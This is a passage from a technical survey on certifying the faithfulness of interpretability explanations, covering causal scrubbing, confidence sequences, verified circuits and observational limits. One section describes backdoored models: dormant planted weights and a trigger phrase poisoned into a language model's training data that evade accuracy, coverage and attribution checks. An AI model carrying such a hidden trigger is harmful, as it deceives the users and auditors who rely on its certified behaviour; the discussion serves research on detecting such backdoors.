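If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how often the outputs agree. Both explanations then get 100%. Geiger and colleagues treat LIME's fidelity measure similarly, as a comparison of two causal models that contain only an input and an output. Behavioural faithfulness is therefore a special case of their theory, with no internal tests.

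The number of swaps grows quickly with the size of the problem. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, with the shapes equal in both or unequal in both. With three possible shapes there are only 81 inputs, but pasting in two internal values from two different sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Their network passes all of them because they built it by hand to follow the explanation. A trained network rarely matches exactly, so they also define a graded version, which needs a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the average. They leave these choices to the user, saying that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation.

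Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test that intervenes only on the network. Suppose somebody claims that one component checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, another does the same for the second number, and a third is irrelevant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping the first component's activation between those two runs should not hurt the network's performance. The irrelevant component's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the claim allows, working back from the output, and measures how much the performance changes.

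Older tests set an activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objects that this can break a network by giving the activation a value it never normally has, even if the component is irrelevant in the sense that its activation carries no useful information about the current input. Replacing the activation with its value on another random input avoids this problem, because that value is normal for the network but unrelated to the right answer. Redwood Research calls the resulting change in performance a reasonable proxy for faithfulness, but concedes that the test cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis.

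### From a score to an estimand

Researchers usually try a few thousand interventions and report the average score. In July 2026, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed treating that average as an estimate of a stated population quantity, the estimand:

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is a distribution of inputs, Π is a distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. If the explanation is a simpler model, Y can be 1 when its output differs from the network's after matching interventions, and 0 otherwise. The estimand is then a population risk over interventions as well as inputs, and the fidelity F is one minus that risk. If every base and source input is equally likely, the two explanations of the small network have fidelities of 0.5 and 1.

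A different score suits the claim that certain components produce a behaviour. One takes a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted version, which doesn't. One then runs the model on the corrupted prompt with the chosen components' activations copied from the clean run, and computes

Y = ( patched − corrupted ) / ( clean − corrupted )

Each term is the strength of the behaviour in that run. Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. A score of 1 means the patch restored the behaviour completely.

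Once Y has a fixed range, Hoeffding's inequality applies. If somebody decides in advance to run n interventions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average score is within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of θ. The 2 inside the logarithm allows for errors in both directions. Solving for n gives ln(2/δ) / 2ε² interventions for a half-width of ε. At 95% confidence, a half-width of 0.05 needs 738 interventions, and a half-width of 0.01 needs 18,445. As with a held-out test, the size of the explanation does not matter. If somebody tests K candidates and keeps the best, the simplest correction is to give each one a failure probability of δ/K.

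### Intervals that survive repeated checking

People seldom fix the number of interventions in advance. They look at the results after, say, a hundred, and stop if the score looks good or carry on if it doesn't. Each look is another chance to be misled by an unlucky sample, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain θ at once with probability at least 1 − δ. One can then stop at any time, for any reason. Asiaee builds a simple one by giving the n-th interval a failure probability of

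δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. Replacing δ with δₙ in Hoeffding's inequality gives the width. A half-width of 0.05 now takes 4,172 interventions instead of 738.

Betting sequences recover most of this cost when the scores vary little. Take a candidate value m for the mean, and imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m. After each score Yₜ, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

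1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m)

where λₜ is a stake chosen before seeing Yₜ. If m is the true mean, the bets gain nothing on average, and a result known as Ville's inequality limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. At 95% confidence, one can therefore reject any m against which the gambler has turned 1 unit into 20.

Suppose an explanation agrees with the model after every intervention, so that every disagreement score is 0, and we want to reject a disagreement rate of 10%. The largest stake that Asiaee allows is one half, which multiplies the capital by 1.05 after each intervention, so the capital passes 20 after 62 interventions. Asiaee's algorithm raises its stake gradually to that maximum, and takes 64 interventions in the equivalent experiment. The Hoeffding sequence takes 889 because its width does not depend on how spread out the scores are between 0 and 1.

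Evaluators may also want to hunt for failures by concentrating on interventions that seem likely to cause them. A plain average would then describe the hunt instead of Π. The remedy is importance weighting. One draws each intervention from a mixture

q = (1 − α)·Π + α·q̃

where q̃ is the failure-seeking distribution, and multiplies the score by Π(I)/q(I). An intervention that the mixture selects ten times as often as Π would gets a weight of one tenth, so the weighted average still estimates θ. Keeping some of Π in the mixture prevents any weight from exceeding 1/(1 − α), or 1.43 when α is 0.3. The Hoeffding interval widens by that factor.

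### Results for digits and a language model

In the first experiment, Asiaee trained a network on MNIST digits and shrank its second hidden layer, which had 512 units, in three ways. One method kept the units whose values vary most, another merged units, and a third kept units at random. Each test took two images, swapped each remaining unit's value with a fixed probability, made the corresponding swaps in the full network and compared the two networks' predicted digits. The table shows the results with 256 units left. The last two columns give the number of swap tests needed to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90 at the milder setting.

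| Simplification | Fidelity, swap probability 0.5 | Fidelity, swap probability 0.1 | Tests needed, Hoeffding sequence | Tests needed, betting sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the most variable units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge neurons | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

Raising the swap probability lowers the same simplification's score from 0.990 to 0.689, and no simplification reaches 0.90 at the higher setting. At the lower setting, even a random half of the units gets a valid certificate, probably because both networks mostly classify the first image when few values are swapped. The test then comes close to measuring ordinary agreement on outputs.

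The choice of score also matters when the interventions are severe. In a separate comparison at a swap probability of 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 when measured by counting different answers and 0.578 when measured from the predicted probabilities, and the two intervals did not overlap. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, Asiaee found no detectable difference between the measures.

Some differences between methods were too small to establish from the data. With 128 units left and a swap probability of 0.5, keeping the most variable units scored 0.493 and merging neurons scored 0.483, but each figure had a margin of 0.046. Running two methods on the same images and swaps gives a more precise comparison. With 256 units, this comparison favoured merging over random selection by 0.033. The Hoeffding margin of 0.067 leaves open the possibility that random selection is better, while the betting margin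 of 0.016 rules it out. A report could therefore validly call the same result inconclusive or established, depending on which bound it used.

In the second experiment, Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 Small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads, that complete sentences about two people. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The behaviour score measures how much the model favours the right name over the wrong one.

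The circuits' average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding margin was about 0.07, too wide to rank them. The betting margin was about 0.005, which separates the 7-head circuit (0.959) from the 13-head circuit (0.972), but not the 3-head circuit (0.964) from the 9-head circuit (0.970). With the betting bound, the 13-head circuit needed 102 tests to certify a recovery of 0.90, and the 3-head circuit needed 110. Asiaee interprets this small difference as a sign of diminishing returns once the core heads are in the circuit. It also means that certifying a recovery of 0.90 does little to help decide which heads belong in the explanation.

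The guarantees held when Asiaee repeated the MNIST evaluation 500 times per setting, checking the intervals after every ten results. The Hoeffding sequences contained the true value every time. The betting sequences were guaranteed to contain it at least 90% of the time, and their lowest observed rate was 93%.

Directing sampling toward likely failures was less successful. On one task, showing that fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with plain sampling, 118 with a sampler that learned from past failures, and 201 with one that had a fixed preference for influential units. Certifying a fidelity just above 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with plain sampling, 3,800 with the learning sampler, and 1,708 with the fixed-preference sampler. Each median comes from only five runs, but the results give little reason to prefer failure-directed sampling for certification. People who want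 to look for failures anyway can do so without invalidating the estimate.

### Guarantees without an average

A fidelity of 0.99 does not rule out rare, serious failures. Two papers from February 2026 instead give worst-case guarantees for circuits, but the guarantees cover different things.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays close to its model's throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all slight alterations of an image. Running a circuit alone requires fixing the rest of the network at some values, often zeros. They join a copy of this fixed circuit to the full network so that both read the same input, then give the combined network to a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's outputs for every input in a region. If the proof succeeds, the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance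 in that region. The proof involves no sampling, so the guarantee has no δ. A second version keeps the image fixed and lets the values in the rest of the network vary over everything the region could produce.

Hadad and colleagues also searched for circuits the ordinary way, by checking agreement only at sampled inputs, and then tested them over the whole region. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of these circuits passed, depending on the dataset. When the values in the rest of the network varied, 33% to 63% of the ordinary circuits passed. The verified circuits all pass by construction and are of similar size. Finding one took about 3 to 90 minutes on average, depending on the dataset and the kind of guarantee, while the ordinary methods took less than a second. These experiments used small vision models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

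Several circuits may agree perfectly with the full network. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two yes/no inputs and six parts, and outputs 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1. The network's output always equals its second input, so a single part that copies the second input reproduces it exactly. So do two other parts together, one that copies the first input and one that checks whether the two inputs differ. Hadad and colleagues would prefer the single part because it is smaller, which is a separate criterion from agreement.

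Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that circuits often change when researchers swap a few of the examples used to find them. They delete each example with probability p, run the search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it turns up in more than a share τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that this decision would stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

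r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

The default for images is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Deleting 99% of the examples would raise r to 59, but each search would use only 1% of the data.

This theorem is about whether the search is stable, not whether the circuit agrees with the model. A search that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable. The experiments also show how unfaithful a stable circuit can be. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits classified 94% of images correctly and the full model only 7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 87% of the images. Anani and colleagues present the 94% as evidence that the circuits capture the concepts in question, and it may be. Part of the gap in accuracy may come from the test itself, which gives each circuit only images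 of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%.

Stability still matters, because an explanation that depends on which crocodile photographs someone happened to collect is hard to trust. But faithfulness has to be tested separately.

### One inequality, two verdicts

The best argument for the division of labour is that the same inequality can bound either kind of faithfulness. Suppose we run 738 tests of the explanation of the small network that starts with b and c, using the same input as base and source in each test. The explanation agrees with the network every time, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate of agreement at 95% or higher. If we run another 738 tests with the source drawn separately, the explanation agrees about half the time, and the inequality puts the true rate within five points of the observed one. Both bounds are correct, and they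 use the same formula, sample size and confidence level. Only the quantity being estimated differs, so the inequality cannot be what makes one of them a test of mechanism.

This also gives the bound a modest role that it can clearly fill. We don't have to find a short code for the explanation or argue about how loose a non-vacuous bound may be. The width of the interval depends on how many interventions we run, and we can run many on a small model because each forward pass takes little compute.

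But somebody must choose the interventions, and the certificate holds only for that choice. Suppose that in the small network the source differs from the base only in b. Then both explanations predict every output correctly, because they disagree only about the roles of a and c. If 90% of the tests are of this kind and the rest use independent inputs, the wrong explanation has a fidelity of 95%. A large enough sample would correctly certify that its fidelity is above 90%.

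A behavioural bound also depends on a distribution, but usually that distribution comes from the model's real inputs. For a lender's model, it is the distribution that applicants come from. Interventions on hidden units have no such natural source. Swapping the activations of half the units between two images of digits puts the network in states that probably no real image would produce. Researchers may disagree about whether this is a demanding test of mechanism or a test of behaviour that never occurs, and more data cannot settle that disagreement.

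Researchers also choose how to align an explanation's variables with the model's neurons. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss real causal structure. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that researchers looked for its variables in the wrong neurons. Researchers don't agree on the form of the causal criterion either. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) finds no consensus on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation.

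Asiaee accepts that the method only estimates a chosen quantity and does not settle whether the explanation captures the real causal structure. He advises reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong. For the digit network that keeps its most variable units, the report would give both 0.990 and 0.689, each with a valid interval, and readers would decide which interventions matter.

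## The view that no guarantee about predictions can certify reasons

Asiaee's method certifies a causal score only after someone has chosen the interventions. Three papers published between June and September 2026 identify limits on what we can learn without interventions or other evidence beyond a record of predictions. Two prove that a guarantee computed from a model's predictions on ordinary data, however tight, cannot establish why the model makes those predictions. The third is philosophical and concerns what we can learn about the world from a faithful explanation of a scientific model.

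### A weight that never acts

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) call a check "prediction-side" if it depends only on the inputs, the right answers and the model's outputs on the certified distribution. Examples are accuracy, calibration (whether events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, for instance) and conformal coverage (how often a set of candidate labels contains the right one).

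Their separation theorem states that two models can get identical results on every prediction-side check and still differ arbitrarily in what they call explanation fidelity. The models' accuracy after deployment can also differ by any margin below one half.

The proof builds such a pair. Take a model that gives each input x a score s(x), and add an extra input v that is 0 throughout the certified distribution. The reliable model ignores v. The compromised model gives it a weight W:

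s′(x) = s(x) + W·v

On the certified distribution, v is 0, so the two scores are equal, and anything computed from the outputs is the same for both models. If v is 1 for some inputs after deployment, the compromised model's score for them rises by W, which can flip its predictions. The extra input v might be a trigger phrase planted by an attacker or a sensor that reads zero in normal conditions.

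To measure fidelity, Shakhovska and colleagues work out how strongly the score responds to a small change in each input, averaged over a set of reference inputs. They then compare this list of sensitivities with the reliable model's list, using the cosine of the angle between the two. For a linear model whose other weights have overall length ‖w‖, the result is

fidelity = ‖w‖ / √( ‖w‖² + W² )

A planted weight five times as large as ‖w‖ gives a fidelity of 0.20. In a numerical check with a planted weight of 8, both models had 82.4% accuracy and 88.2% coverage on the certified distribution. The compromised model's fidelity was 0.19, and its accuracy fell to 40.9% once v became active.

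Shakhovska and colleagues put PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds in the prediction-side class. This is right about what the bounds certify, since both models have the same population risk, but not quite right about how the bounds are computed. The Occam bound depends on the predictor's code length and the PAC-Bayes bound on its distance from the prior, and an extra weight can change both. If the reliable model has a 100-bit code and the planted weight adds 16 bits, the Occam penalty on 10,000 samples rises from 0.060 to 0.065.

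So a compression bound can differ between the two models, but the difference doesn't show which one is compromised. Suppose v is a smoke sensor that read zero throughout the test period, and the good model uses it. The compromised model, which ignores the sensor, then has the shorter code and gets the better bound.

An input that is exactly zero for every example is an idealisation, so a second theorem covers inputs that are nearly dormant. If v has a standard deviation of at most ε on the certified distribution, the difference between the two models on the prediction-side checks shrinks to zero with ε, but the fidelity gap remains. In a simulation, the models' coverage differed by less than 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, while the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4. Estimating coverage to within 0.005 takes about 74,000 samples by Hoeffding's inequality, so a test of ordinary size would miss the difference.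 A large enough sample would reveal it, unless v is exactly zero.

### Does the explanation have to mention it?

Suppose we use the reliable model as an explanation of the compromised one. On the certified distribution, it always gives the same output as the compromised model. It also gets the computation right there, because both models add up the same weighted inputs and W always multiplies zero. If the explanation claims to cover only inputs like those in the sample, it leaves out nothing that affects the output on any of them. It is false only if it also claims that the compromised model would ignore v elsewhere.

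An interchange intervention confined to the certified distribution would also pass the explanation, because swapping the value of v between two inputs from that distribution replaces a zero with a zero. Causal tests confined to that distribution therefore share this weakness with tests based on predictions. Accuracy drops only after the distribution changes, which every risk bound excludes by assumption.

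Someone who fears a planted trigger still has good reason to want an explanation with a wider scope. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under the theorem's constraints, nobody can certify a closed model against such failures before deployment, and they recommend arrangements such as audits by the vendor or placing the weights in escrow. But detecting the trigger in their example doesn't require the weights, because anyone who can send the model an input with v set to 1 will see the output change. The obstacle is the restriction to sampled inputs, which doesn't apply to a customer who can choose the inputs. In practice, it is hard to know which inputs to try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10²⁰ five-word phrases, too many to test them all for a trigger.

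### Is a sensitivity map a faithful explanation?

The fidelity score compares one model with another, not an explanation with the model it explains. The compromised model's sensitivity map is perfectly accurate and lists W along with every other weight, but the model scores low because its map differs from the reliable model's. The score is useful for measuring how far a model has drifted from a trusted reference, but it doesn't measure faithfulness in any of the three senses set out earlier.

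The map is also less structural than Shakhovska and colleagues suggest. A sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes when an input changes, so anyone who can compute the score for arbitrary inputs can also compute the sensitivities, without knowing what happens inside the network. Two networks that compute the same score for every possible input have the same sensitivity map, even if they work in different ways. The map contains more information than a sample of predictions because it covers inputs outside the sample, but that information is still about the network's behaviour.

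A map can also miss an input that matters. Suppose the compromised model adds W to the score only when v is above 0.5. Near v = 0, a small change in v doesn't affect the score, so the sensitivity is zero. To find the weight, someone has to think of measuring sensitivities at inputs where v is near 0.5.

This seems to be roughly what happened in Shakhovska and colleagues' test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages. When a fifth of one class's training messages contained the phrase, adding it to other messages changed the model's prediction as intended 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained without it. Coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. But their explanation check, a gradient-based measure of how much each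 token matters, also found nothing, because they ran it only on clean messages, which never contained the phrase. They report this as a limit of their approach.

A similar attack on a simpler linear model gave a more encouraging result, because the drift in the model's attributions tracked the attack fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. As the attackers' share of the training messages rose, their success rate went from 28% to 88% and the drift from 0.10 to 0.18. Accuracy on similarly poisoned validation data also rose, from 73% to 89%, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have been reassured.

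However, the certificate in the same paper allows a drift of up to 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned model would have passed. An unpoisoned model trained on 2,400 messages had a drift of 0.18, so drift alone doesn't show whether a model was attacked or just had a fairly small training set. Shakhovska and colleagues had to look at which features had changed, and found that fragments of the planted cue made up half of the twenty largest increases.

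### The observational floor

A dormant weight does not affect the predictions that a bound covers. Features that always coincide are a harder case, because the model uses one and not the other on every input. For example, the lender's model rejects people for their ethnicity, so an explanation that cites their district is wrong even about the applicants in the sample.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove how badly an observer can do in such cases. They consider all the candidate causal models that fit the observations perfectly. The distance d between two candidates is the share of permitted interventions after which they give different answers. For any method that learns only from observations, and for at least one candidate that might be the truth,

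expected error under intervention ≥ ½ · (largest d between two candidates)

To prove this, let A and B be the two candidates that are farthest apart. Both fit the observations, so the method receives the same data whether A or B is true, and its answers can't depend on which one it is. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any model it proposes to A and to B add up to at least d. The method's expected error is therefore at least d/2 in at least one of the two cases.

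In the lender's case, take a rejected applicant who belongs to the group and lives in the north. We can move the applicant to the south, or change the applicant's group but not the address. The ethnicity rule and the district rule lead to opposite decisions after either edit, so d is 1 and the floor is one half. Someone who guesses the ethnicity rule is right about both edits if the lender uses that rule, and wrong about both if the lender uses the district rule. Guessing a rule that rejects people for either reason gets one edit wrong whichever of the two the lender uses.

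More data of the same kind doesn't lower the floor if the deciding combinations never occur. The result is about the worst case, so an observer may well guess the right model, but can't confirm the guess from the observations. The floor applies only to learning from observations alone, so it doesn't count against a statistical bound on the results of interventions, such as Asiaee's.

### Asking until the candidates agree

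Khanzadeh and colleagues propose to intervene until it no longer matters which candidate is right. Their method, interventional separation selection (ISS), starts with every candidate that fits the observations and a limit R on how far an intervention may depart from the observed input. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which two of the remaining candidates disagree.
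2. Carry it out on the real system and record the answer.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted something else.

ISS stops when no permitted intervention within the limit separates any two survivors. If the true model was among the candidates at the start, it is still among the survivors, because it never predicts a wrong answer. The survivors therefore all agree with the true model on every permitted intervention within the limit, including those nobody tried. This guarantee has no failure probability δ. One can also check the stopping condition without knowing the true model, since the condition depends only on the survivors.

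Several candidates may remain, and ISS does not choose between them. They can still differ in their predictions for larger interventions or in details that never affect the answers.

The experiments used images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the second digit, and otherwise it selects the third. The label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, digits of 5 or more are always close to red and lower digits close to green, so a network can get every label right by using either shape or hue.

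Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images, so a held-out risk bound for them would have been very low. Khanzadeh and colleagues then changed one digit at a time, by recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits. A rule based only on hue disagrees with those labels just as often, which suggests that the networks had learned to use hue.

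A few exceptions in the training data made a large difference. With 60,000 images, disagreement on the edits fell to 3% when one digit in ten had a random hue, but was still 13% when one in a hundred did. The floor disappears in both cases because the deciding combinations occur in the training data, but the networks need a lot of data to learn from them when they are rare.

For the audits, Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks that are easier to examine. A separate small network converts each digit into a single number, the percept, and the output depends on the percept of the selected digit. The auditor doesn't know how each percept depends on shape and hue. A candidate explanation fills in 72 values for this relationship, and the observations leave 69 of them unconstrained or only loosely constrained.

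Each image could be edited in about 210 ways, with a total change in hue of up to 0.5 on a scale from green (0) to red (1). ISS needed 13.6 interventions per image on average. It needed 7.6 for networks trained only on matching hues and 21.1 for those trained with random hues. Networks trained with random hues rely mostly on shape, and their percepts vary with the handwriting, so the observations provide less information about any one digit. Choosing edits at random, with the same stopping rule, required about eight times as much total change to the image.

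The true percepts were among the candidates for 96% of the images. For those images, Khanzadeh and colleagues checked every certificate against every permitted intervention, and the certificates held in all 1,728 runs to within 0.05 in the output probability. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were void, meaning that some survivor was off by more than 0.05 on an intervention the certificate covered.

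A simpler version with pure red and green ink shows why so few questions can be enough. Each of the three percepts could depend on shape, on colour, on both together or on either one, which gives 4³ = 64 candidates. Distinguishing 64 possibilities takes at least six yes/no answers, and ISS never needed more than six.

### When the truth is not on the list

A second group of networks had a bypass. They computed a percept for the pointer digit but chose between the other two digits by a separate route, so they did not use the percept, just as the small three-input network did not use its spare unit w. In every candidate explanation, the network used the percept.

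ISS only tries interventions on which the candidates disagree. Here they all agreed that changing the pointer's percept would redirect the network, so ISS did not test that claim. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed interventions on the percept and set the limit R to 1, 97% of the runs ended with a void certificate, and nothing in the runs showed that it was void.

The proposed remedy is to try some random interventions afterwards and see whether the surviving candidates predict the results. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the void certificates. It isn't surprising that many passed, since a certificate that is wrong about 5% of interventions has a 36% chance of passing twenty random checks. Detecting such a certificate with 95% probability takes about 60 checks, the same number it took to certify 95% agreement for a surrogate. The deterministic guarantee therefore depends on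 an assumption about the list of candidates, and the way to test that assumption is with an ordinary statistical bound over interventions.

The bypass networks also show that editing the input is not enough to identify a mechanism. In the red-and-green version, ISS could edit only the images, and it certified that the pointer's percept depended on colour. Every prediction about image edits was correct, but the certificate was wrong about the percept, which tracked the digit's size and matched it for 99% of the digits with mismatched colours. It was the separate route that used colour.

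### Does patching a layer escape the limits?

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's sparse-autoencoder certificate replaces a model's activations at one layer, so it depends on more than the model's predictions. Two models with identical outputs can have different activations and get different certificates. This makes the certificate structural by Shakhovska and colleagues' definition, and their theorem doesn't cover it.

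But a check that the theorem doesn't cover can still miss the compromised model. Suppose the two models differ only in how they respond to a token that never occurs in the sampled text. On that text, they have the same activations at the patched layer and the same layers after it, so their reconstructions, patched losses and certificates are also identical.

The result could differ if the planted weight sits after the patched layer and multiplies an internal value that is normally zero. An imperfect reconstruction might make that value slightly positive, and the weight would then change the output. The reconstruction-loss gap would grow, but a reader would naturally attribute the increase to the autoencoder.

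Khanzadeh and colleagues' experiments also suggest that recording activations can't replace changing the inputs. Their auditor had a log of the percepts and outputs for 3,000 images. A percept that depends on shape and one that depends on hue can take the same values on all 3,000, so the auditor couldn't tell from the log which kind a network had. Patching goes further than recording because it alters the activations, but it makes only one alteration per input, chosen to resemble the original.

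### From a faithful explanation to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation and a reliable model, meaning one whose predictions match what happens in the world, don't together justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. Their reason is that neither faithfulness nor reliability shows that the model works in the same way as the phenomenon.

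Proponents of this view give three cases, each harder to detect than the last. The first is a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, which examined networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that drive a prediction, pointed to the markers that label the left and right sides of the X-ray. The maps were faithful, because swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease and were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

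In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the disease in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest the way patients are positioned for the X-ray as an example. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which feature the model uses. If no such patient turns up, someone has to create the case, perhaps by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about how the images were taken.

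The third case has no misleading feature. Two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only the first uses the same internal steps as the phenomenon. Each model has an explanation that is perfectly faithful to it. A scientist who happens to have the first model will form a true belief about the phenomenon, while a scientist with the second will form a false one on equally good evidence. Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist was lucky and doesn't have knowledge.

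One could reply that scientists can build causal assumptions into a model so that it has to share the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin answer that the structure then comes from the assumptions rather than the explanation. The assumptions are also limited in detail, since they may fix which steps there are and how they connect without fixing how the model carries out each step.

Oh and Jin allow that explanations of reliable models can suggest hypotheses, provided that other theory or experiments bear on them. Their argument is convincing against treating reliability and faithfulness as proof, but weaker against treating them as evidence. A medical test can be positive in a healthy patient, but a positive result still supports a diagnosis if healthy patients test positive less often than sick ones. Whether accurate models usually share the structure of what they predict is also a question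 about frequencies. Oh and Jin could fairly respond that answering it would again require other theory or experiments.

This problem is separate from whether an explanation is faithful to its model. "The network relies on the left and right markers" is a faithful explanation, and it is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to use the network. It fails only as an account of the disease. Even a perfect test of faithfulness would not answer Oh and Jin's question, and an auditor who only wants to know what the model does can ignore that question.

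The third case has a counterpart in which the network replaces the phenomenon and the explanation replaces the model. Two explanations can match a network on every input while only one has the right internal steps, as with the mirrored pair. But researchers who have a network's weights can set any internal value and rerun the network as often as they want, which a radiologist can't do with a patient's lungs.

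## How much disagreement does a non-vacuous bound allow?

For their certificate, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal patch one layer of a network with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction. But they count the reconstruction as faithful as long as the bound stays below a uniform guesser's loss, so the patched model's predictions can differ greatly from the original's and still meet the criterion.

### The threshold in bits

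Llama-3-8B has a risk of 5.30 bits per token, and a uniform guesser's loss is 16.97. Suppose we have unlimited data, so the allowances for sampling error vanish, and no input ever needs a feature outside the pool. The certificate is then the patched model's risk plus the reconstruction-loss gap ε. The patched model's risk is at most 5.30 + ε, so the certificate is non-vacuous whenever

5.30 + 2ε < 16.97, or ε < 5.83

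Increasing the loss by 5.83 bits divides the probability of the correct next token by about 57. After smoothing, Llama's average loss corresponds to a probability of 2.5% for the correct token. A patched model that assigned it only 0.045% would still be just inside the limit.

The limit is half the model's advantage over the guesser, or about 4.2 bits for GPT-2 Small and 6.0 bits for Gemma-2B. It also depends on the vocabulary size. Doubling the vocabulary with unused tokens would raise the guesser's loss by one bit and the limit by about half a bit, without improving any prediction.

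### Llama layer by layer

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal patched Llama at eight different layers. The table gives losses, gaps and divergences in bits. The KL divergence measures how far the patched model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. The fourth column is the asymptotic floor, their term for the level the certificate approaches as the sample grows. The fifth is the first sample size at which the stricter exact-P certificate passed, among sizes that started at 10,000 and rose in steps of 20,000.

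| Layer | Patched model's loss | Gap | Asymptotic floor | Samples needed | KL divergence | Same top prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | Never passes | 12.1 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | Never passes | 11.1 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | Never passes | 7.7 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | Never passes | 5.9 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 450,000 | 3.9 | 36.2% |
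| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 150,000 | 3.0 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 90,000 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 67.0% |

Layer 20 passes, although the patched and original models have the same most likely token only 36% of the time. The exact-P penalty accounts for nearly all of the 450,000 samples. The formula in Theorem 1 doesn't include this penalty and would require only about 280 sequences.

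Patching at layer 20 also lowers accuracy on multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy falls from 70.5% to 56.0%. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, it falls from 63.4% to 44.1%.

Layer 16 misses the threshold by 0.08 bits, only because of support mismatch. About 5.2% of inputs use a feature outside the pool, which adds 0.88 bits to the floor. Without that term, the floor would be 16.17 bits and the layer would pass, with 18% agreement on the top prediction. It would also pass if the mismatch rate were below 4.7%. More calibration text might lower the rate that far, since at layer 30 doubling the text from 1.12 to 2.24 million tokens cut the mismatch from 1.8% to 0.3%.

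The certificate ranks the layers sensibly, since layers with lower floors generally have lower KL divergence, more agreement and smaller losses of accuracy on the reasoning tests. But its pass mark is poorly placed.

### Why the early layers fail

A poor result at an early layer could mean that the reconstruction is bad or that the many later layers magnify a small error. To separate the two, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the patched and original models at different numbers of layers after the patch. The difference right after the patch reflects the quality of the reconstruction, and the growth in that difference shows how much the later layers magnify the error.

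Both causes mattered. Patches at layers 4 and 8 caused a noticeable difference immediately, which grew sharply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits. Patches at layers 12 to 20 caused a smaller initial difference, but it grew over more layers. At layers 24 to 30, the difference started small and hardly grew. If the number of remaining layers alone explained these results, the differences right after the patch would have been similar at every depth.

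So the gap depends partly on how sensitive the rest of the model is, which isn't a property of the SAE. The setup may also have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, since the experiments kept only 64 features per token and EleutherAI's Llama SAE normally uses 192.

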